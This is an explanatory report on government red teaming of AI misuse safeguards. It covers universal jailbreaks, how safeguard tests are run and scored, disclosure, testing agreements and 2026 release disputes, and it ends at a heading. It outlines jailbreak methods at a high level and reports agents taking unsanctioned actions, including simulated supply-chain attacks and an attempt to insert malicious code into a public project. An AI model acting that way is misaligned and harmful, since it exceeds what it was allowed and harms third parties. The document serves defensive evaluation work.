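# Testing AI misuse safeguards for government: the work, the agreements behind it and how to get hired

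## What government safeguards teams do

Companies that build advanced AI models add safeguards against serious misuse, such as getting help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The British government, and to a lesser extent the American one, employs researchers to defeat those safeguards with the companies' permission, a practice security specialists call red teaming. The researchers report what they find to the company, which can then fix the weakness, and to officials, who have to judge how well the safeguards work. The best documented government team of this kind is in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and jobs on the team are civil service posts.

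*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then used automated attack software, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the reporter that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. They do this voluntarily because the institute has no regulatory power. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for the work: governments need to understand the risks of AI, and developers need help strengthening their systems.

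### The layers of protection

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm. Most large developers use several at once. The easiest way to see how they work together is to follow a harmful request through a hosted chatbot, which runs on the company's own computers.

Before the request arrives, the company has decided who may hold an account, and it may reserve its least restricted models for customers it has vetted. A classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful text, can then screen the request. If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. Another classifier can screen the answer. Later, sometimes much later, a monitoring system can search the records of many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. The company can ban the account and patch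 any weakness the user found.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards such as account bans keep dangerous people off it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working as new attacks appear. A later post, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, separates the model's own safety training from system-level measures such as real-time monitors. This distinction matters in practice. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute tested an OpenAI model's conduct before release with the cyber classifiers switched off, to see what the model would attempt with nothing to block it.

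Stacking safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says developers use it to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the report's picture of defence in depth as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up.

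Suppose refusal training and a classifier each stop nine in ten harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, only one request in a hundred gets past both. But a determined attacker will look for wording that defeats both layers, and can reuse it once they find it. This is a good reason to attack the safeguards together as well as separately, and the institute's principles list both kinds of exercise as evidence that a developer might gather.

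Most safeguards in the stack stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use or ban their accounts. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. UK AISI regards system, access and maintenance safeguards as largely infeasible for these open-weight models and treats protecting them as a separate research problem.

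### Why one bad answer matters less than a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The red team cares most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. Davies (2025), in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasted them with one-off cases of a model saying something toxic. He compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that lets anyone who has it consistently get harmful, accurate information out of the model.

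The difference matters because serious harm usually takes a long project. Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, make mistakes, and come back to ask what went wrong. If each trick worked only once, they would need a new one at every step, and each failed attempt would leave a trace that the monitoring system could detect. A universal jailbreak would let them get the model's help throughout the project.

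It also explains why public impressions of jailbreaking are confusing. Developers guard most heavily against a narrow set of requests, especially those about biological weapons, and much less against the rest. As Davies pointed out, a new model can look robust in its developer's report while people on social media quickly post toxic output from it. Both the report and the posts can be accurate, because the people posting may never have encountered the strongest safeguards.

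AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even a jailbreak that isn't universal is dangerous when it targets a high-risk field. That seems right when a project depends on one difficult step, because a single correct answer about that step may be all the person lacked.

### Safeguards evaluation and capability evaluation

Capability evaluations test whether a model knows something dangerous, while safeguards evaluations test whether a malicious user can get it out. UK AISI drew this distinction in an early job notice, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, posted when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, before its name changed in February 2025. It said its Safeguard Analysis Team studied "attacks that unlock unsafe model capabilities, as opposed to evaluating unsafe capabilities themselves".

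In 2026, the institute evaluated both the capabilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability evaluation, it had the model attack simulated computer networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model was clearly able to attack poorly protected networks but failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. For the safeguards evaluation, expert red teamers tried to make GPT-5.5 help with hacking that OpenAI's rules prohibit. In six hours, they developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

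Careless testers can mistake the effect of safeguards for a lack of capability, or the reverse. A model that refuses to take part in a hacking exercise will look less able than it is, so capability testers often have the safeguards removed. The AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, which is separate from its safeguards team, did this for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with safeguards engaged. Conversely, if a jailbroken model gives a useless answer, the safeguards may still have had some effect, or the model may never have known the answer. To help tell which, testers can compare the answer with that of a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed.

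UK AISI used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools), to test whether jailbreaking a model also makes it less competent, which would make a successful attack less alarming. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* reports that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often without a jailbreak, and that jailbroken agents kept enough of their ability to carry out coherent, multi-step misuse. The institute has since used AgentHarm, including tasks it keeps unpublished, to test models' safeguards before release.

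The risk depends on the two results together. Breaking a weak model's safeguards gives an attacker little, but the same six hours of work would give them far more on a stronger model. A safeguard that was good enough for last year's model may therefore not be good enough for its successor, even if it is just as hard to break.

### How the UK team took shape

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. According to The New York Times, by May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

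The Safeguard Analysis Team described in the early job notice had two sub-teams. Emerging Threats studied how new functions in current and future advanced AI systems would change the institute's view of their security against misuse. Evaluations and Red Teaming built and ran tests of how easily an attacker could defeat the protections. The team covered both traditional computer security and attacks specific to machine learning.

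The institute's research agenda, published after the change of name, still listed Safeguard Analysis as its own area, alongside Control and Alignment. The safeguards researchers combined automated attacks with long manual ones by in-house jailbreaking specialists. They also worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, and wrote guidance that developers could use to test their own safeguards.

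The arrangement had changed by 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to prospective applicants, described a single Red Team with three sub-teams. The Misuse sub-team is concerned with people who want to use the model to do harm, and the other two with the model itself. Alignment looks for signs that a model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging research. Control tests the measures meant to contain such a model if one exists. Findings published under the Red Team's name are therefore not always about misuse safeguards. In one example, GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks without being asked to attack.

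The Misuse sub-team probably inherited the old Safeguards Team's job, and the Red Team around it is probably a wider grouping. The AI Security Institute's job notices and research pages do not describe the change as a renaming, but there is good evidence of continuity. The institute credits *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* to its "Safeguards Team" and files the paper under "Red Team", and its blog now puts the Red Team label on safeguards posts going back to February 2025. In *UKAISI Red-Team*, the research training programme MATS describes Davies as both "Safeguards Team Lead" and leader of the Red Teaming group. *Sub Team Lead*, the institute's job notice for the head of the Control sub-team, traces that group to earlier work on control, which suggests that the Red Team is more than the Safeguards Team under a new name.

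The AI Security Institute's job notice *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, gives the most detailed account of the present job. It named Eric Winsor and Davies as the sub-team's leaders. The projects it lists include testing a company's safeguards and writing a report the company can act on, building software that attacks safeguards automatically, and building a benchmark for systems that monitor for misuse across many interactions. The sub-team also studies data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. This is misuse only in a broad sense, since the attacker may be an outsider who never opens an account. The sub-team shares its findings with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, senior UK officials and other governments.

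### The US centre and other institutes

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the centre would stay inside the agency. By the time Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not by itself mean that the centre has turned to more advanced systems.

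The centre's remit is more about capabilities than safeguards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The named concerns are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. The listed duties don't mention trying to break American companies' misuse safeguards, although the agreements and a general duty to help improve security could cover such work.

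The centre has still done such work, and the documented cases are joint ones with the British institute. When both were still called the AI Safety Institute, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, examining its biological capabilities and the strength of its safeguards separately, according to Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST says the centre's joint research with UK AISI led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News.

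Little is documented about safeguards testing elsewhere. The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, but describes no safeguards testing at any of them. According to the AI Security Institute, an international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation, a broader subject than breaking safeguards. Anyone hoping to do this job in Canada, Japan or Singapore, or at the European Union's AI Office, would have to ask the organisation there whether it employs people to do it.

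## How a safeguards test is run, scored and reported

A safeguards test runs in a cycle: testers agree with the developer on the harms to test and the access they will have, look for ways past the protections, score and report what they find, and attack again after the developer makes changes. The best documented cycle ran from May to August 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in the model GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The main account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), comes from OpenAI, the company under test. UK AISI welcomed the account and confirmed that it had received in-depth access, but added no findings of its own.

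### Choosing the harms and the attacker

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, the AI Security Institute says developers should begin by writing down what their safeguards are supposed to achieve. For example, if a usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the developer should turn this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Unlike the policy, which only forbids behaviour, this requirement can be tested. The developer should also state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, because a lone novice and a well-funded group of trained biologists require different tests.

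When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, it used the definition of misuse in OpenAI's own policies. This was fair to the company, since the testers could not mark it down for answering questions it had never meant to block, but it did not show whether the policies covered the right questions. Testers who ignore the developer's scope can break something the developer barely defended and wrongly report it as a failure of its strongest protections.

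### Agreeing on the configuration

OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get. They had prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, helpful-only versions of the models, and the company's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the testers could probe one part of the system at a time, and stopped banning their accounts so they could continue after setting off alarms.

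Anthropic made similar arrangements for UK AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected one and then adapt it to each added layer of defence. An ordinary user sees only that a request has failed, but the testers could also see the classifiers' scores and so tell whether their last change of wording had brought the request closer to getting through.

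Real attackers have none of this privileged access, so such tests may make safeguards look weaker than they are. OpenAI acknowledges the difference but says the access makes the search more efficient, and that UK AISI found faults that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. This is a good defence of the access as a way to find faults early, but a weaker defence of the test's numbers. If a tester who can see the monitor's reasoning breaks a safeguard in five hours, an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer. However, outsiders far outnumber the testers and have no deadline, and only one of them has to succeed and post the method online.

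Testing only the model, and not the product around it, is also a mistake. UK AISI's end-to-end tests found configuration faults that let malicious content into or out of OpenAI's product without triggering moderation. Testing the model and its classifiers in isolation would probably have missed these faults, since each part could have been working as designed.

### Searching by hand and with software

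UK AISI's team for the OpenAI work combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. They found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors by hand and with automated techniques. In the Anthropic work, government testers built software that refines an attack step by step, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI published its own automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

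The clearest comparison of people and software comes from outside government. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested in July 2026 whether four leading models would help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. They tried 1,000 combinations that the software picked at random and 500 that experts guided. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

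| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

With expert guidance, the share of successful attacks rose from about 6 to 77 percent for Grok and from about 2 to 46 percent for Gemini. Random attacks and expert attacks succeeded most often against the same models and domains, with a correlation of 0.93. Automated search therefore seems good at finding weak spots, but it doesn't reliably show how much a skilled person could do with them.

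Testers can also overestimate a model's safeguards by replaying jailbreaks copied word for word from the internet. Developers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, so a model that blocks all of them may still comply with a close variant. For this reason, Timm and colleagues mostly kept the underlying idea of each attack and wrote a new version.

### Scoring what the testers find

The simplest measure is a success rate. Testers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the model and count how many the attack gets it to answer. The cut-off for calling an attack universal is a convention. An attack that works on 74 percent of requests would not count as universal under FAR.AI's definition, but it would still be very useful to a criminal.

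Success rates also don't measure the quality of the answers, so testers compare them with answers from a helpful-only model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute warns against treating compliance as a direct measure of risk, because a novice may be unable to use even an accurate answer.

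UK AISI's best-known measure is the time its experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak. The Trends Report compares tests for biological misuse on two models released six months apart. For the first model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, a difference the institute puts at roughly 40-fold.

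Davies rightly calls attack time a rough metric, because the result depends on who is attacking and how soon they have the right idea. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Still, a 40-fold difference is too large to put down to luck alone. The institute plausibly attributes it to several companies adding layers of protection and putting more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. The models' greater intelligence appears to have contributed little. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

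Attack times also vary widely within a single model. Davies said his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for the biological misuse requests its developer guarded against, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single robustness score for a whole model hides such differences and is close to meaningless, so results need to be reported with the domain they apply to.

FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of using its toolkit until it finds one universal jailbreak. Dollar costs are easier to compare across models than expert hours, because the same software attacks each model. The estimate assumes a low-effort attacker and is not a market price. It is also lower when the attacker needs a jailbreak for only one domain. For Grok, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost about $24.

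Finally, testers can count how many times the monitoring system flags them while they develop an attack. The count matters because the finished jailbreak may go undetected even though building it took hundreds of clumsy attempts. With account bans switched off, testers can finish the attack and then judge whether an ordinary user would have been banned before finishing it. A high count is reassuring only if the company acts on its flags and the attacker cannot keep opening new accounts.

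### When the testers find nothing

No number of failed attacks can prove that a safeguard has no working jailbreaks. FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks, and its random search tried 1,000 of them. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if 1,000 fair random draws produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or some 300,000 working jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million. The expert-guided attacks also failed, which makes a number that high less likely but doesn't show that it is zero.

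FAR.AI also left out dynamic attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. UK AISI's testers do use them. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety documentation records that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI then blocked the specific attacks the institute had reported, but the institute expected more red teaming to uncover similar jailbreaks. This does not contradict FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, since FAR.AI used a narrower range of attacks and tested after those fixes.

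In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes a clean result as "not a certificate of safety". It shows only that someone using this toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak. That would put off many people acting alone, but $14,000 is not much money for a criminal gang or a government.

### Reporting faults and fixing them

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the summer of 2025, and the two teams met roughly once a week. In response, OpenAI's engineers changed the product in some cases and corrected policy enforcement in others. They also gave some classifiers extra training in areas where they were weak. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against the monitors as a test set to measure whether the monitors were improving.

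The developer has to decide how broad a fix to make. Blocking the exact attack in the report is quick, but a small variation may still work. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations to get them past Anthropic's classifiers, the company chose to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A broader fix like this is easier when the report explains why the attack works instead of only giving a prompt that succeeded.

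Some faults are much quicker to fix. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent and found two new ones. CAISI's experts at first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using during the session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. The victim would have been the user, so this was a test of product security more than of misuse safeguards. Retraining a classifier would probably take longer.

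Researchers outside government have a harder time getting faults fixed. In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre proposed adapting the methods software companies use to receive reports of security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the new programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports could help. Professional Security notes that they also advised companies to have a process for handling reports before inviting them. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and his co-authors are less hopeful in their AI Frontiers article. To report a weapons-related jailbreak through either company's programme, a researcher must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company then grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see. In Gleave's experience,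 developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to act on it.

### Testing again

Testers have to attack a fix to find out whether it works, so UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. The institute's experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. Usage monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user doing the same, and OpenAI would eventually have banned the account.

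Retesting is easy to neglect close to launch, and it can fail for mundane reasons, such as the configuration problem that Digital Watch reported in the GPT-5.5 test. A developer in that position can fairly say that it responded to the findings, but not that the institute confirmed the fix. Testing also continues after launch. Anthropic kept giving the government testers its newest classifiers, and the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment.

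### Turning a test result into a claim about risk

Someone still has to decide whether seven hours, or $14,000, is enough. The institute's *Principles* sets out five steps for this, starting with the written requirement. The developer then describes the safeguards it plans to use and gathers evidence that they work, preferably with outsiders collecting or checking some of it. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute recommends showing this justification to outside critics and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

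The *Principles* leaves open how much evidence is enough. AISI addressed that question in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT and published in May 2025. The paper gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In the example, an imaginary developer uses red teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. It may have to test the parts separately and combine the results. It then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far that effort would deter real misuse. The model also uses capability evaluations and assumptions about who the attackers are.

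Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to misuse an unprotected model, and its help would raise each one's chance of causing a disaster by 1 in 1,000. That comes to 0.2 extra disasters a year, or one every five years. Now suppose the red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes weeks of skilled work, and the developer estimates that 19 in 20 of these people would give up. The expected number falls to 0.01 a year, or one a century. If someone then posts a working jailbreak online, getting past the safeguards takes only minutes, and the risk rises back towards one disaster every five years. The imaginary developer therefore keeps measuring the risk after release, for example through a bounty programme, and improves its safeguards or changes how it offers the model if the estimate rises too far.

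This method is useful because it requires the developer to state what a red-team result is supposed to prove. The 19 in 20 figure is its weak point, because red teamers can measure how long an attack takes them but not how many would-be terrorists would lose patience, and the final figure depends on both. The institute presents its example as one possible path, and it is more useful for exposing a developer's assumptions than for producing a precise risk estimate.

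### Handling unguarded models

Turning safeguards off for a test creates its own risk. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test of cyber capabilities in which AI agents had open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no resulting harm but paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, changed how it designs them and resumed most of the work.

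## How testing agreements give access and shape releases

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American testing centre rely on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models, since neither can order a company to hand one over. These agreements determine what their red teams can attack, when they can start and whom they may tell. In 2026 the White House forced one model off the market, slowed the release of another and, for a time, asked American companies to keep new models from the British testers until American testers had seen them.

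### What an agreement settles

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each sets out how the centre will get access to major new models before and after their public release, and provides for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding. A company could therefore stop sharing its models without breaking the law.

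In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Rozen, Acharya and Shakil later reported for Reuters that the details had disappeared from the department's website. The AI Security Institute describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary and ongoing.

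NIST's notice and the companies' accounts of the 2025 tests reveal some of the terms, but none of them reproduces an agreement.

| What the parties must settle | What the public accounts reveal | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Models and timing | The US centre gets major new models before and after release | Which models count as major, and how many days the testers get |
| Safeguards | In 2025 both companies shared prototypes, unguarded models and internal documents | Whether they must do the same for the next model |
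| Confidentiality | Testers saw tools and safeguard details that the companies keep private | Who else in government may see them |
| Who sees the findings | The company does, and the US centre planned to prepare its feedback with the British institute | Whether the company can limit further sharing |
| Publication | Companies and institutes have published selected results | Who can edit or block a publication |

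The gaps matter most when a safeguard fails a test. If a company can block publication, the public may hear only about faults the company has already fixed. Some secrecy is still necessary, because a full report on an unpatched jailbreak would help attackers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes more detailed promises, all to the US government. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic says it will give designated government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, though it does not say how early. It also promises to assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators and to provide computing power for government testing. When it discovers a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently.

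### One test or continuing access

The simplest arrangement is a single test before launch, which gives the public a dated result for a named model. The American and British institutes jointly ran such a test on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the findings in each domain and points to a longer technical report.

By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic preferred to give government testers continuing access. OpenAI chose not to tie UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards to one launch, and concluded that such collaborations can go deeper than one-off evaluations. For example, OpenAI could build a new test configuration in response to what the institute had just found. Anthropic likewise found that testers who keep working on a system learn it well enough to uncover more complex weaknesses. During critical phases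 it kept daily communication channels open with the government teams.

This is a convincing argument for continuing access as a way to improve safeguards. A tester with one week before launch may spend most of it learning how the product works, and the company may have no time to fix what the tester finds. But continuing access also serves the companies' own interests, since it need not produce a verdict on any particular release. Outsiders may learn that the safeguards improved over the summer without learning how good they were when the model was released. The institutes could both improve safeguards and inform outsiders by working with a company all year and publishing a short result at each launch.

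### From a finding to a release decision

After a government tester reports a jailbreak and the developer tries to fix it, the developer's leadership still decides whether to release the model, and may release it with known weaknesses.

OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 is a recent example of what the public learns about this process. Such documents, often called system cards, describe a new model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. According to Penligent, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks and expected that there were more to find. This frank disclosure shows that the fixes were partial and that OpenAI knew this when it launched the model.

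The institute's finding did not stop the launch, and under current practice it probably could not have. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so if one were enough to block a release, none of those systems could have gone on sale. A finding is more likely to affect the conditions of a release, such as how closely the company monitors use or who gets the model first.

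UK AISI can advise a developer to delay a release but cannot force it to. The American centre's agreements do not give it a veto either. Other parts of the US government have more power, as Anthropic learned in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

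Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's response back to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after launch. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order relied on export control law, which restricts foreigners' access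 to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a commercial model over such a finding, almost all new releases would halt. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

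Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that the flaw was narrow. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker gained little by using the jailbreak. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Its first statement also left out the exploit code and mentioned only simple, previously known vulnerabilities.

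The government had some reason to worry even if the Amazon result was harmless in itself. A safeguard that fails within days of launch may have other flaws, and officials could not yet know whether the next one would expose more dangerous abilities. That would justify an urgent investigation, but it is a weaker reason for an order that disconnected every user, especially when officials did not explain their evidence in writing.

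Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable sends blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. The government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

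The testing centre, then called CAISI, played a part in the return. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. CAISI's role in the original order is much less clear. It is part of the Commerce Department, but there is no public evidence that it found the jailbreak or recommended the suspension. It is also unclear how much its favourable review influenced the decision to lift the controls. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not separate the centre's technical judgement from the political one.

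The dispute exposed a practical problem for red teams, which is that companies and governments had no shared scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
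- How easily can someone obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first question, since weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this would make it harder to treat every bypass as an emergency, but the company and the government could still disagree about how to score the same jailbreak.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened less severely with OpenAI in the same month. On 26 June, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety says the reported reason was concern about cybersecurity, as with Fable. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Like Anthropic, it wanted a repeatable procedure for later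 models.

The model with the worse test results drew the milder government response. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, yet the government ordered it withdrawn from foreign nationals. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, and officials asked OpenAI to release it in stages. Timing may partly explain the difference, since GPT-5.6 was not yet public and officials could ask OpenAI to hold it back. A red teamer therefore can't assume that a more severe finding will lead to stronger government action.

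Lutnick's letter to Anthropic suggests that officials meant to stay involved. According to the Center for AI Safety, he reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to address security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity.

### Washington's new framework and its claim to go first

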